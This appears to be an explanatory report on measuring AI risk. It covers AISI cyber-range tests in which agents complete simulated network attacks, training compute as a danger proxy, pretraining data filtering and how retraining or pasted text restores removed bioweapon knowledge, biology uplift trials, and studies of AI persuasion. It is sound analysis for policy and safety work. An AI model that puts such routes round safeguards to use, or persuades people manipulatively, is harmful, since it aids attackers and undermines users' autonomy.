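Each tenfold increase in tokens adds a fixed number of steps, which varies by model. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and AISI notes that an operator needs no particular technical skill to raise the token budget. The seven-step range was harder, and the newest models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of its steps on average. No run got past the third step.

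The models also improved when the token budget stayed the same. The table compares this improvement with the improvement from a larger budget on the 32-step range. The figure for 100 million tokens comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average steps completed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 | Budget of 10 million tokens | 1.7 to 9.8 | 8.1 steps (5.8 times as many) |
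| Budget: 10 to 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 to about 16 | About 6 steps (1.6 times as many) |

Replacing the model, which reflected 18 months of progress, added about eight steps, while a tenfold token budget added about six. The difference is much larger as a ratio, but GPT-4o's very low starting point exaggerates it. Neither comparison shows which factor matters more in general, because there is no natural way to equate months of progress with tokens, and a hundredfold budget would give a different answer from a tenfold one.

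The second row is the cleaner experiment because the model's weights are the same at both budgets, so any gain must come from the additional work. The first row combines all the changes between the two models, including how much computation and data were used to train them and how well they use tools. The number of tokens can't explain the improvement in that row, but the row doesn't show which of those changes did. It also doesn't show what GPT-4o would have done with 100 million tokens, because AISI ran it only up to 10 million.

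Steps also differ in how long they take. The best run in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent, but AISI estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would therefore take longer on average. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

### Newer models finish the attack

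Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI gave it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished three times and averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6. If the trend in the table above continues that far, Opus 4.6 would have needed a budget ten times as large, about a billion tokens per attempt, to match that average.

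AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish the seven-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the longer range in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 steps with 100 million tokens. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the difference between three and six could be luck.

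The March study found no plateau, but McFadyen and colleagues at AISI later found that two of five models plateaued on the 32-step range. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off at a low level, probably because it wasn't capable of going further. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, with few steps left to complete. The other three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Extra tokens therefore help most when a model is capable enough to make progress and still has steps left to complete.

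A minimum budget also seems necessary. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that can complete the attack. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the smallest number of tokens that any agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take:

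tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

So a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. AISI also gives rounded figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These figures rise faster than the formula implies, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

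The same effect changes estimates of how long a task the best models can complete. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, measured by the hours an expert would need, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. In May, the longest task in that set was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60 percent faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of it.

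None of these tests measured harm to a real organisation. AISI gave the agents access to the simulated network at the start, used no active defenders, and didn't penalise the agents for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but doesn't claim the same for well-defended ones. On a defended network, a long attack might be easier to catch, since each extra action gives defenders another chance to notice it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions a related argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with either model without its safeguards.

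### Where extra tokens don't help

Extra tokens improve results much less on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the largest they tried.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
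|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests are partly due to small increases in the budget, since the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is a clearer case, because a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The researchers also let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they weren't, so some of the benefit came from the feedback.

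AISI suggests that additional computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An intruder on a computer network usually finds out at once whether a command worked, so more tokens mean more useful attempts. Someone planning a laboratory procedure may wait days for a result, and extra reasoning by the model may add little in the meantime, though this is an inference because none of these tests involved laboratory work.

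An agent can also use many tokens without getting closer to its goal. *RangeFactory* (2026) built 1,148 simulated networks by placing each of 287 attack sequences in four surroundings. The best model failed on nearly half of them, even with detailed information about the targets. Adding irrelevant computers to a network reduced success only moderately but made the agents spend much more effort exploring. A high token count may therefore mean that an agent is making progress on a hard task, or that it is searching in the wrong place.

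### What a long run costs

If an agent summarises its record, the main limits on a long run are how well the model can use more tokens and whether the operator will pay for them.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run of up to 50 million tokens on a single cyber task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The average is equivalent to 20 cents per million tokens if a run uses its full budget. This is far below GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, partly because providers usually charge less for text that a model has just read. An attempt with 100 million tokens would cost $20 at the lower rate and at least $1,000 at the full list price, or $50 for each of the 20 hours that a human expert would need.

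Failed attempts cost money too. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the study, therefore proposes measuring the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If ten attempts cost $20 each and three succeed, each success costs about $67. When the token budget per attempt is very small, the cost per success is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker trying to keep costs down would stop an unsuccessful attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start a new one, provided the failed attempts hadn't alerted anyone.

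Cost is a serious obstacle when a model is too weak for the task, because each additional step requires multiplying the token budget. If its trend from 10 to 100 million tokens continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 40 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. Even at 20 cents per million, that comes to about $8,000 per attempt, and the trend might well stop before then. Mythos Preview sometimes completed all the steps with 100 million tokens. An attacker who can get access to the stronger model would probably find it cheaper to switch than to buy hundreds of times as many tokens for the weaker one.

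McFadyen and colleagues point out that well-funded groups could get the results seen with large budgets, while those seen with small budgets are within reach of people with less money. Falling prices narrow that gap, but slowly for any one model. If the price per token halved, the same money would buy twice as many tokens, enough for Opus 4.6 to complete about two more steps out of 32.

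## How well does the scale of training predict danger?

Training compute predicts general ability fairly well among models built at about the same time with similar methods. It predicts any particular dangerous skill much less well, and better methods keep changing how much ability a given amount of computation produces. AISI's comparison of GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.6 did not establish how much of the newer model's gain came from more training and how much from better training.

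### Three correlations in a row

Heim and Koessler (2024) set out a three-step case for using training compute as a sign of danger. More compute correlates with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Imperfect correlations weaken quickly when they are chained together. Suppose each of the three were 0.8, a made-up value, and each quantity depended only on the one before it. Then:

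correlation of compute with risk = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51 squared), even though every step looked strong.

The evidence for the steps is also uneven. Researchers have measured how error falls with compute across hundreds of training runs. They have tested how capability rises as error falls, and found exceptions. The step from capability to risk rests mostly on argument. A more capable model can help with more dangerous projects, and its failures will affect more people because more will use and depend on it. But Heim and Koessler note that a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders,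 and how well a society's institutions cope with emergencies.

### What ten times the data does to prediction error

Researchers call a model's prediction error on real text its loss. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If text were perfectly predictable, a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

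Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra error from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

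Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were off. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the error from limited data about 13 percent too large for a typical run. The two versions, with the original constants unrounded, are:

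Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Re-fit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table covers Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a hypothetical version trained on ten times as much text. The sums may be off by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Part of the loss | Original constants | Re-fitted constants |
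|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of text (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited model size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited data, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| **Total** | **1.921** | **1.974** |
| Limited data, 14 trillion tokens | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| **Total with ten times the data** | **1.852** | **1.931** |
| Reduction in loss | 3.6 percent | 2.2 percent |

Training on ten times the text takes ten times the compute, since the number of parameters stays the same. By the 6ND rule, compute rises from about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to 5.9 × 10^24. The loss falls by 2 to 4 percent. With the original constants, the probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 14.6 to 15.7 percent. With the re-fitted constants, dividing the extra compute evenly between a larger model and more text would cut the loss by 2.7 percent, slightly more than adding text alone.

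These figures make the gain look smaller than it is, because most of the loss is unpredictability that no training can remove. Ten times the data eliminates 27 to 30 percent of the error that training could remove. The calculation also extrapolates the formula to 28 times as much text as the longest training run used to fit it.

A comparison from the same paper shows that two models trained with about the same compute can differ noticeably in ability, even when their predicted losses are close. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 1 to 2 percent lower than Gopher's. But it did better on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

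### From prediction error to a dangerous skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large change in a small subject. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from texts on a dangerous branch of virology, and a model's loss on those texts falls from 2 to 1, a huge improvement. That improvement lowers the model's average loss by only 0.001. The imaginary Chinchilla's average loss fell by 43 to 68 times as much, but that figure doesn't show whether the model improved more or less on virology than on other subjects.

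Abilities can also appear suddenly while error falls smoothly. Heim and Koessler suggest that this is partly because people often care whether a whole task succeeds. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, then:

chance of success = (chance of getting each step right)^20

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time. Its success rate rises to 36 percent if it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and to 82 percent at 99 percent. A test that recorded only complete successes would show a leap in ability, although accuracy at each step had risen by only nine percentage points. Researchers who could measure the steps separately might predict the leap, but choosing the right steps to measure is hard, particularly for a crime that nobody has yet attempted with a model.

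On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. On several of those tasks, performance improved again in even larger models. Someone who knew only the training compute couldn't predict which tasks would behave this way.

### The case for counting operations

Compute has practical advantages that better predictors of danger lack. One is that developers can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler point out that developers plan large training runs carefully because of the cost, so these estimates should be good. They also note that developers can use the estimates to decide how well to protect the weights against theft during the run.

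Outsiders can also check the scale of training. A company that rents out chips can record how long a customer used them without seeing the customer's code, text or weights. Testing a model's abilities usually requires much closer access to the model.

A limit on compute is also harder to evade than a limit based on a test score. A developer who stays under a compute limit while using the same methods has to accept a weaker and presumably less dangerous model. With a test-score limit, the developer might lower the score on that test without making the model much less capable.

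A rule based on compute mainly affects organisations that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed an optimistic price of $1.80 per chip per hour and left out salaries and failed experiments. Few university groups or small companies would spend close to $70 million.

Most people who propose compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger accurately. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute and cost can be poor proxies, but argues that they may be "the only tenable proxy available" until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. If a company only has to register a model that crosses the threshold, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork.

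### Hooker's objection

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute limit to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling such limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that a count of training operations leaves out extra computation done when the model is used, which can greatly change what it can do.

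Heim and Koessler agree that the proxy is crude, but think Hooker misjudged the purpose of the limits. They would use compute to select models for closer examination. Once a model crosses the limit, its developer would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions could apply from the start, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly measure a contaminant's concentration first and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is high.

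This reply deals well with false alarms, since a harmless model trained with a lot of compute only gets an unnecessary examination. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the limit, which never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler expect other rules to catch some of these, and suggest combining compute with capability tests or the number of users. How much the gap matters depends on how easily developers can now make a capable model with little compute.

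### The same ability for less computation

The switch from Gopher to Chinchilla is an early example of a gain in efficiency. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend a tenfold increase in compute mainly on size, with 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the advice to grow both equally and found that it held up. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), this change alone cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with the largest savings for the largest models.

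Gains like this accumulate. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Chips also become cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of that ability over three years from $70 million to about $3 million, which many more organisations could afford.

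Regulators could lower the training-compute threshold as methods improve. Heim and Koessler see the case for this but also see reasons to raise it, since models near the threshold may turn out to be harmless and, as computing gets cheaper, the threshold would cover more and more small developers. A fixed number of operations doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, and it is uncertain whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold.

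Developers don't always aim for the lowest loss, either. Hoffmann's rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. With Chinchilla's compute, for example, a developer could train a model a tenth of the size on ten times the text. The formula gives this smaller model a loss 2 to 3 percent higher, but it would need only about a tenth of the computation to produce each token. A criminal with modest hardware might find the slightly weaker model more useful, even though both models took the same compute to train.

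Distillation saves even more compute. A developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one, so the small model benefits from the large one's training without repeating it. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per token for each of the larger model's parameters, or 8.1 × 10^23. Even if a regulator counted both, the total would be about 2 percent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

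The arithmetic doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability such a student would gain. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the main threats to compute limits, because a developer could use it to get comparable capabilities with much less computation and stay below the limit.

### Computation that the usual count leaves out

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute of the main training run, partly because scaling laws describe only this stage. Another reason was that later adjustments used little compute, usually around 1 percent of the main run's and at most about 14 percent in the language models they knew of. They also thought it impractical to recount the total each time another company adjusted a model.

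Reinforcement learning makes this advice harder to defend. At the earlier estimate of ten operations per parameter per token, 1 percent of Llama 3.1 405B's compute would be enough for about 94 billion tokens of reinforcement learning. If a developer trained a model of that size on 9.4 trillion such tokens, this stage would take as much compute as the main run. The total would double, but a count of only the main run would still be 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

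Improvements made after the main training run can increase ability by much more than their share of compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. To account for this, they ask evaluators to test the improved version. That is sensible for a model the filter has already selected, but it doesn't help the filter select models.

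They also warned that compute would become a worse proxy if the main training run became less important, and expected any such change to be gradual. The trend described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the change has begun. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a likely example, since it reportedly took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. Ranking the two by compute would have put the newer flagship second. OpenAI has published neither figure, so the comparison rests on outside estimates.

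Estimates of training compute can be too imprecise to show whether a model exceeds a limit. In the least precise grade of Epoch AI's database, a model listed at 10^25 operations could plausibly have taken anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. That range extends from far below most proposed limits to above 10^26. A regulator that can demand the developer's records would not have this problem, but journalists and independent researchers do.

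A model trained below a compute limit could also match models above it if given a larger token budget during use, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes as a threat to the whole approach of setting such limits. But the paper also argues that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount of computation would be unlikely to benefit from most of it. Counting computation during use toward the limit would create another problem, because whether a model exceeded the limit would then depend on how each customer used it.

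### The same amount of text with different content

In 2025 two groups trained otherwise similar models on the same amount of text, with and without material on dangerous subjects, so comparing the models shows the effect of the text's content rather than its amount.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and AISI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, or about 2.3 × 10^22 operations by the 6ND rule. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as the names of certain viruses and laboratory techniques. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. The "weak filter" model had the same main training text, but in the last stage of training a second program reviewed the flagged documents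 and let some back in. The researchers made up for the removed text so that every model processed the same number of tokens. Using the second program added less than 1 percent to the compute.

They then gave the models WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related biology. Its questions are meant to be fairly harmless but to indicate whether a model knows the surrounding subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also used WMDP questions, and they describe the size of their models only as "medium". Random guessing scores 25 percent on these exams, so the last column gives the share of the score above 25 percent that filtering removed.

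| Experiment | Score without filter (percent) | Score with filter (percent) | Above-chance score lost (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 52.8 | 39.9 | 46 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | 52.8 | 41.2 | 42 |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7 | 30.8 | 33 |

The drop of a third at Anthropic amounts to only 2.9 percentage points, because even the unfiltered model scored little better than chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored higher and filtering lowered the score by more. But always picking the longest answer on that exam scores 46 percent, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent and the filtered ones about 34, so filtering still removed roughly half of the above-chance score. When the models had to judge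 each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

The models in both experiments kept their ordinary knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 school and university subjects outside the filtered areas of biology. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code at the setting they chose, although their results for mathematics were noisier.

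Filtering thus greatly changed one hazardous kind of knowledge while leaving training compute and general ability about the same. A regulator who looked only at compute would have rated the filtered and unfiltered models as equally dangerous. However, the experiments measured answers to exam questions, and a model that knows more virology can't necessarily guide someone through laboratory work.

### How long the ignorance lasts

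Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further to try to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did this with about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the main training run. The attack took 17 hours on two chips and, by the 6ND rule, used less than a thousandth of the original compute. The researchers admit that a determined attacker could easily train for longer, but they think the shortage of good text on dangerous topics would be a bigger obstacle than the computation, since the WMDP exams and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to prepare.

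Users can get around filtering far more easily by pasting the removed material into the prompt. When the researchers put the abstract of a biology paper before a question about it, the filtered models answered well. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked these answers, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

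Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training, and some of the models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents. This fits the results, but it is a hypothesis.

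Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer has removed from a model's training data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of the training text for its downloadable model. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could do this kind of work but reveal very little about it. Two commercial models with the same published compute might therefore differ in how much they could help someone make a weapon, and neither announcement would mention the difference.

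It is unclear how well filtering would work on much larger models. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may fail a question because the relevant papers were filtered out of its training data, while a far more capable model might work out the answer from the ordinary biology that remained. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes and see whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models narrows as compute grows.

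## What do tests of capability say about potential harm?

Tests of capability are a better guide to potential harm than training compute because they measure what a model can do. But a model that does well on a test may not be as useful in a real attack. In 2025 a leading model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. That summer, beginners who used models of the same generation in a real laboratory completed virus-making tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

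### Closer to harm than training compute

O'Brien and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train models on filtered and unfiltered data, but the models' scores on a biology exam were far apart. Tests can also detect gains from reinforcement learning, distillation or better methods, even when those gains took little compute.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain from compute to error to capability to risk, and testing a model's capability directly skips the first two steps. With a made-up correlation of 0.8 for each step, compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk, while a perfect measure of capability would account for 64 percent (0.8 squared). A test with a correlation of only 0.8 with real ability would account for 41 percent, so much of the advantage depends on the quality of the test.

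How well a test indicates potential harm also depends on whether it measures the relevant ability. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, written for the European Commission's research centre, warns that a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk and that a model with middling general scores can still be dangerous. For example, a test of general reasoning might not reveal that a model can help with a biological weapon. Vanschoren therefore recommends separate tests for each kind of risk, designed with specialists such as biologists and cybersecurity experts.

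### How researchers build a dangerous-capability test

Test designers start with a threat scenario, which describes who might do harm and how. They work out the steps that person would have to complete, choose tasks that represent those steps, and decide what counts as success. They also need a human baseline, meaning the results people get without the model.

A good example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts.

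| Part of the test | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Someone with almost no laboratory experience, and no expert to ask, tries to make a virus from its genetic sequence |
| Steps | Growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles |
| Stand-in tasks | The same steps with a common research virus that makes cells glow green |
| Human baseline | Beginners with search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, but no language models |
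| Pass level | For cell growing, three successful transfers to fresh dishes, with at least 85 percent of the cells alive after the second and third |

Each of these choices affects what a result means. A trial with beginners provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from a model because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. The stand-in virus keeps the volunteers safe, but a dangerous one might be harder or easier to make.

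Pass levels are partly arbitrary too. After the trial, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had been able to give participants only a little of the starting DNA. They made the change before anyone analysing the results knew who had used a model, so it couldn't have been meant to favour either group.

The baseline allows researchers to calculate uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it:

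uplift ratio = share who succeed with the model ÷ share who succeed without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Most tests of biological knowledge don't include such a comparison. They measure only how the model answers questions by itself, which is much cheaper than running a laboratory for two months.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This group got access to new models, including GPT-5, as they came out.

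The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and made them pick materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Result | With language models | Internet only | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
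| Growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent | 1.28 |

The first row is based on nine successes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Before the trial, the researchers expected success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. The tasks proved much harder, and a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

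Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 percent chance that the models help at all. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

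The language-model group also tended to get further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group got that far. The language-model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models couldn't reliably guide a beginner through this work in eight weeks. It makes a fivefold or tenfold benefit on a typical task unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the doubling that its designers expected.

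### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners with many of the same models on work that needed no laboratory, such as answering virology questions and writing code to design DNA. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted beginners also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

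The lowest plausible uplift in this study is about the same as the highest plausible uplift for a typical task in the laboratory trial. This study measured the accuracy of answers, while the laboratory trial measured the share of people who finished a task. Only ten people did the written tests, though each did many of them. Even so, the difference is too large to ignore, and anyone who had seen only the computer-based results would have expected far more uplift in the laboratory trial.

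One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from the DNA-assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 before doing any work by hand. A good model should be able to make that choice from the sequences alone.

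In the original analysis, 56 people in the language-model group had asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 percent) made the correct DNA, which looked like a failure of manual skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was 41 percent.

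Those 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with correct advice. The reanalysis acknowledges that nobody can know how the others would have done. It still weakens the case for treating poor manual skill as the main obstacle, and better models can remove the obstacle of bad advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect later trials to find more uplift, but as of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models to test this. The same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test uses raw experimental data, which is messier than exam questions, but it measures how well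 an agent interprets results rather than how well a beginner produces them.

### Changing minds with text alone

Persuasion is easier to test than harms that require a laboratory, because an experiment can include the actual effect on people. Someone using a model to persuade needs only a way to get its text to the target.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model's persuasive effect is the average difference in the final rating between people it tried to persuade and a control group. The researchers also measured how much each of several changes to a model increased this effect.

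| Change | Estimated gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, across all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the compute, where later training was the same | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, downloadable models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
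| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The third row is the most striking for anyone who judges danger by training scale. Outside estimates put the two versions of GPT-4o at the same compute, so the researchers attribute the gain to post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after the main training run. By the trend in the first row:

gain from compute ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in compute)

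A gain of 3.5 points in persuasiveness would take about 160 times the compute, if the trend continued that far. Grok-3 used an estimated twelve times the compute of GPT-4o but was less persuasive than GPT-4o's March version, scoring 9.1 points compared with 11.8.

For the method in the fourth and fifth rows, the researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, this model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 points. Based on the trend for models with the same later training, moving to the 405-billion-parameter version, which took 50 times the compute to train, would give a similar gain.

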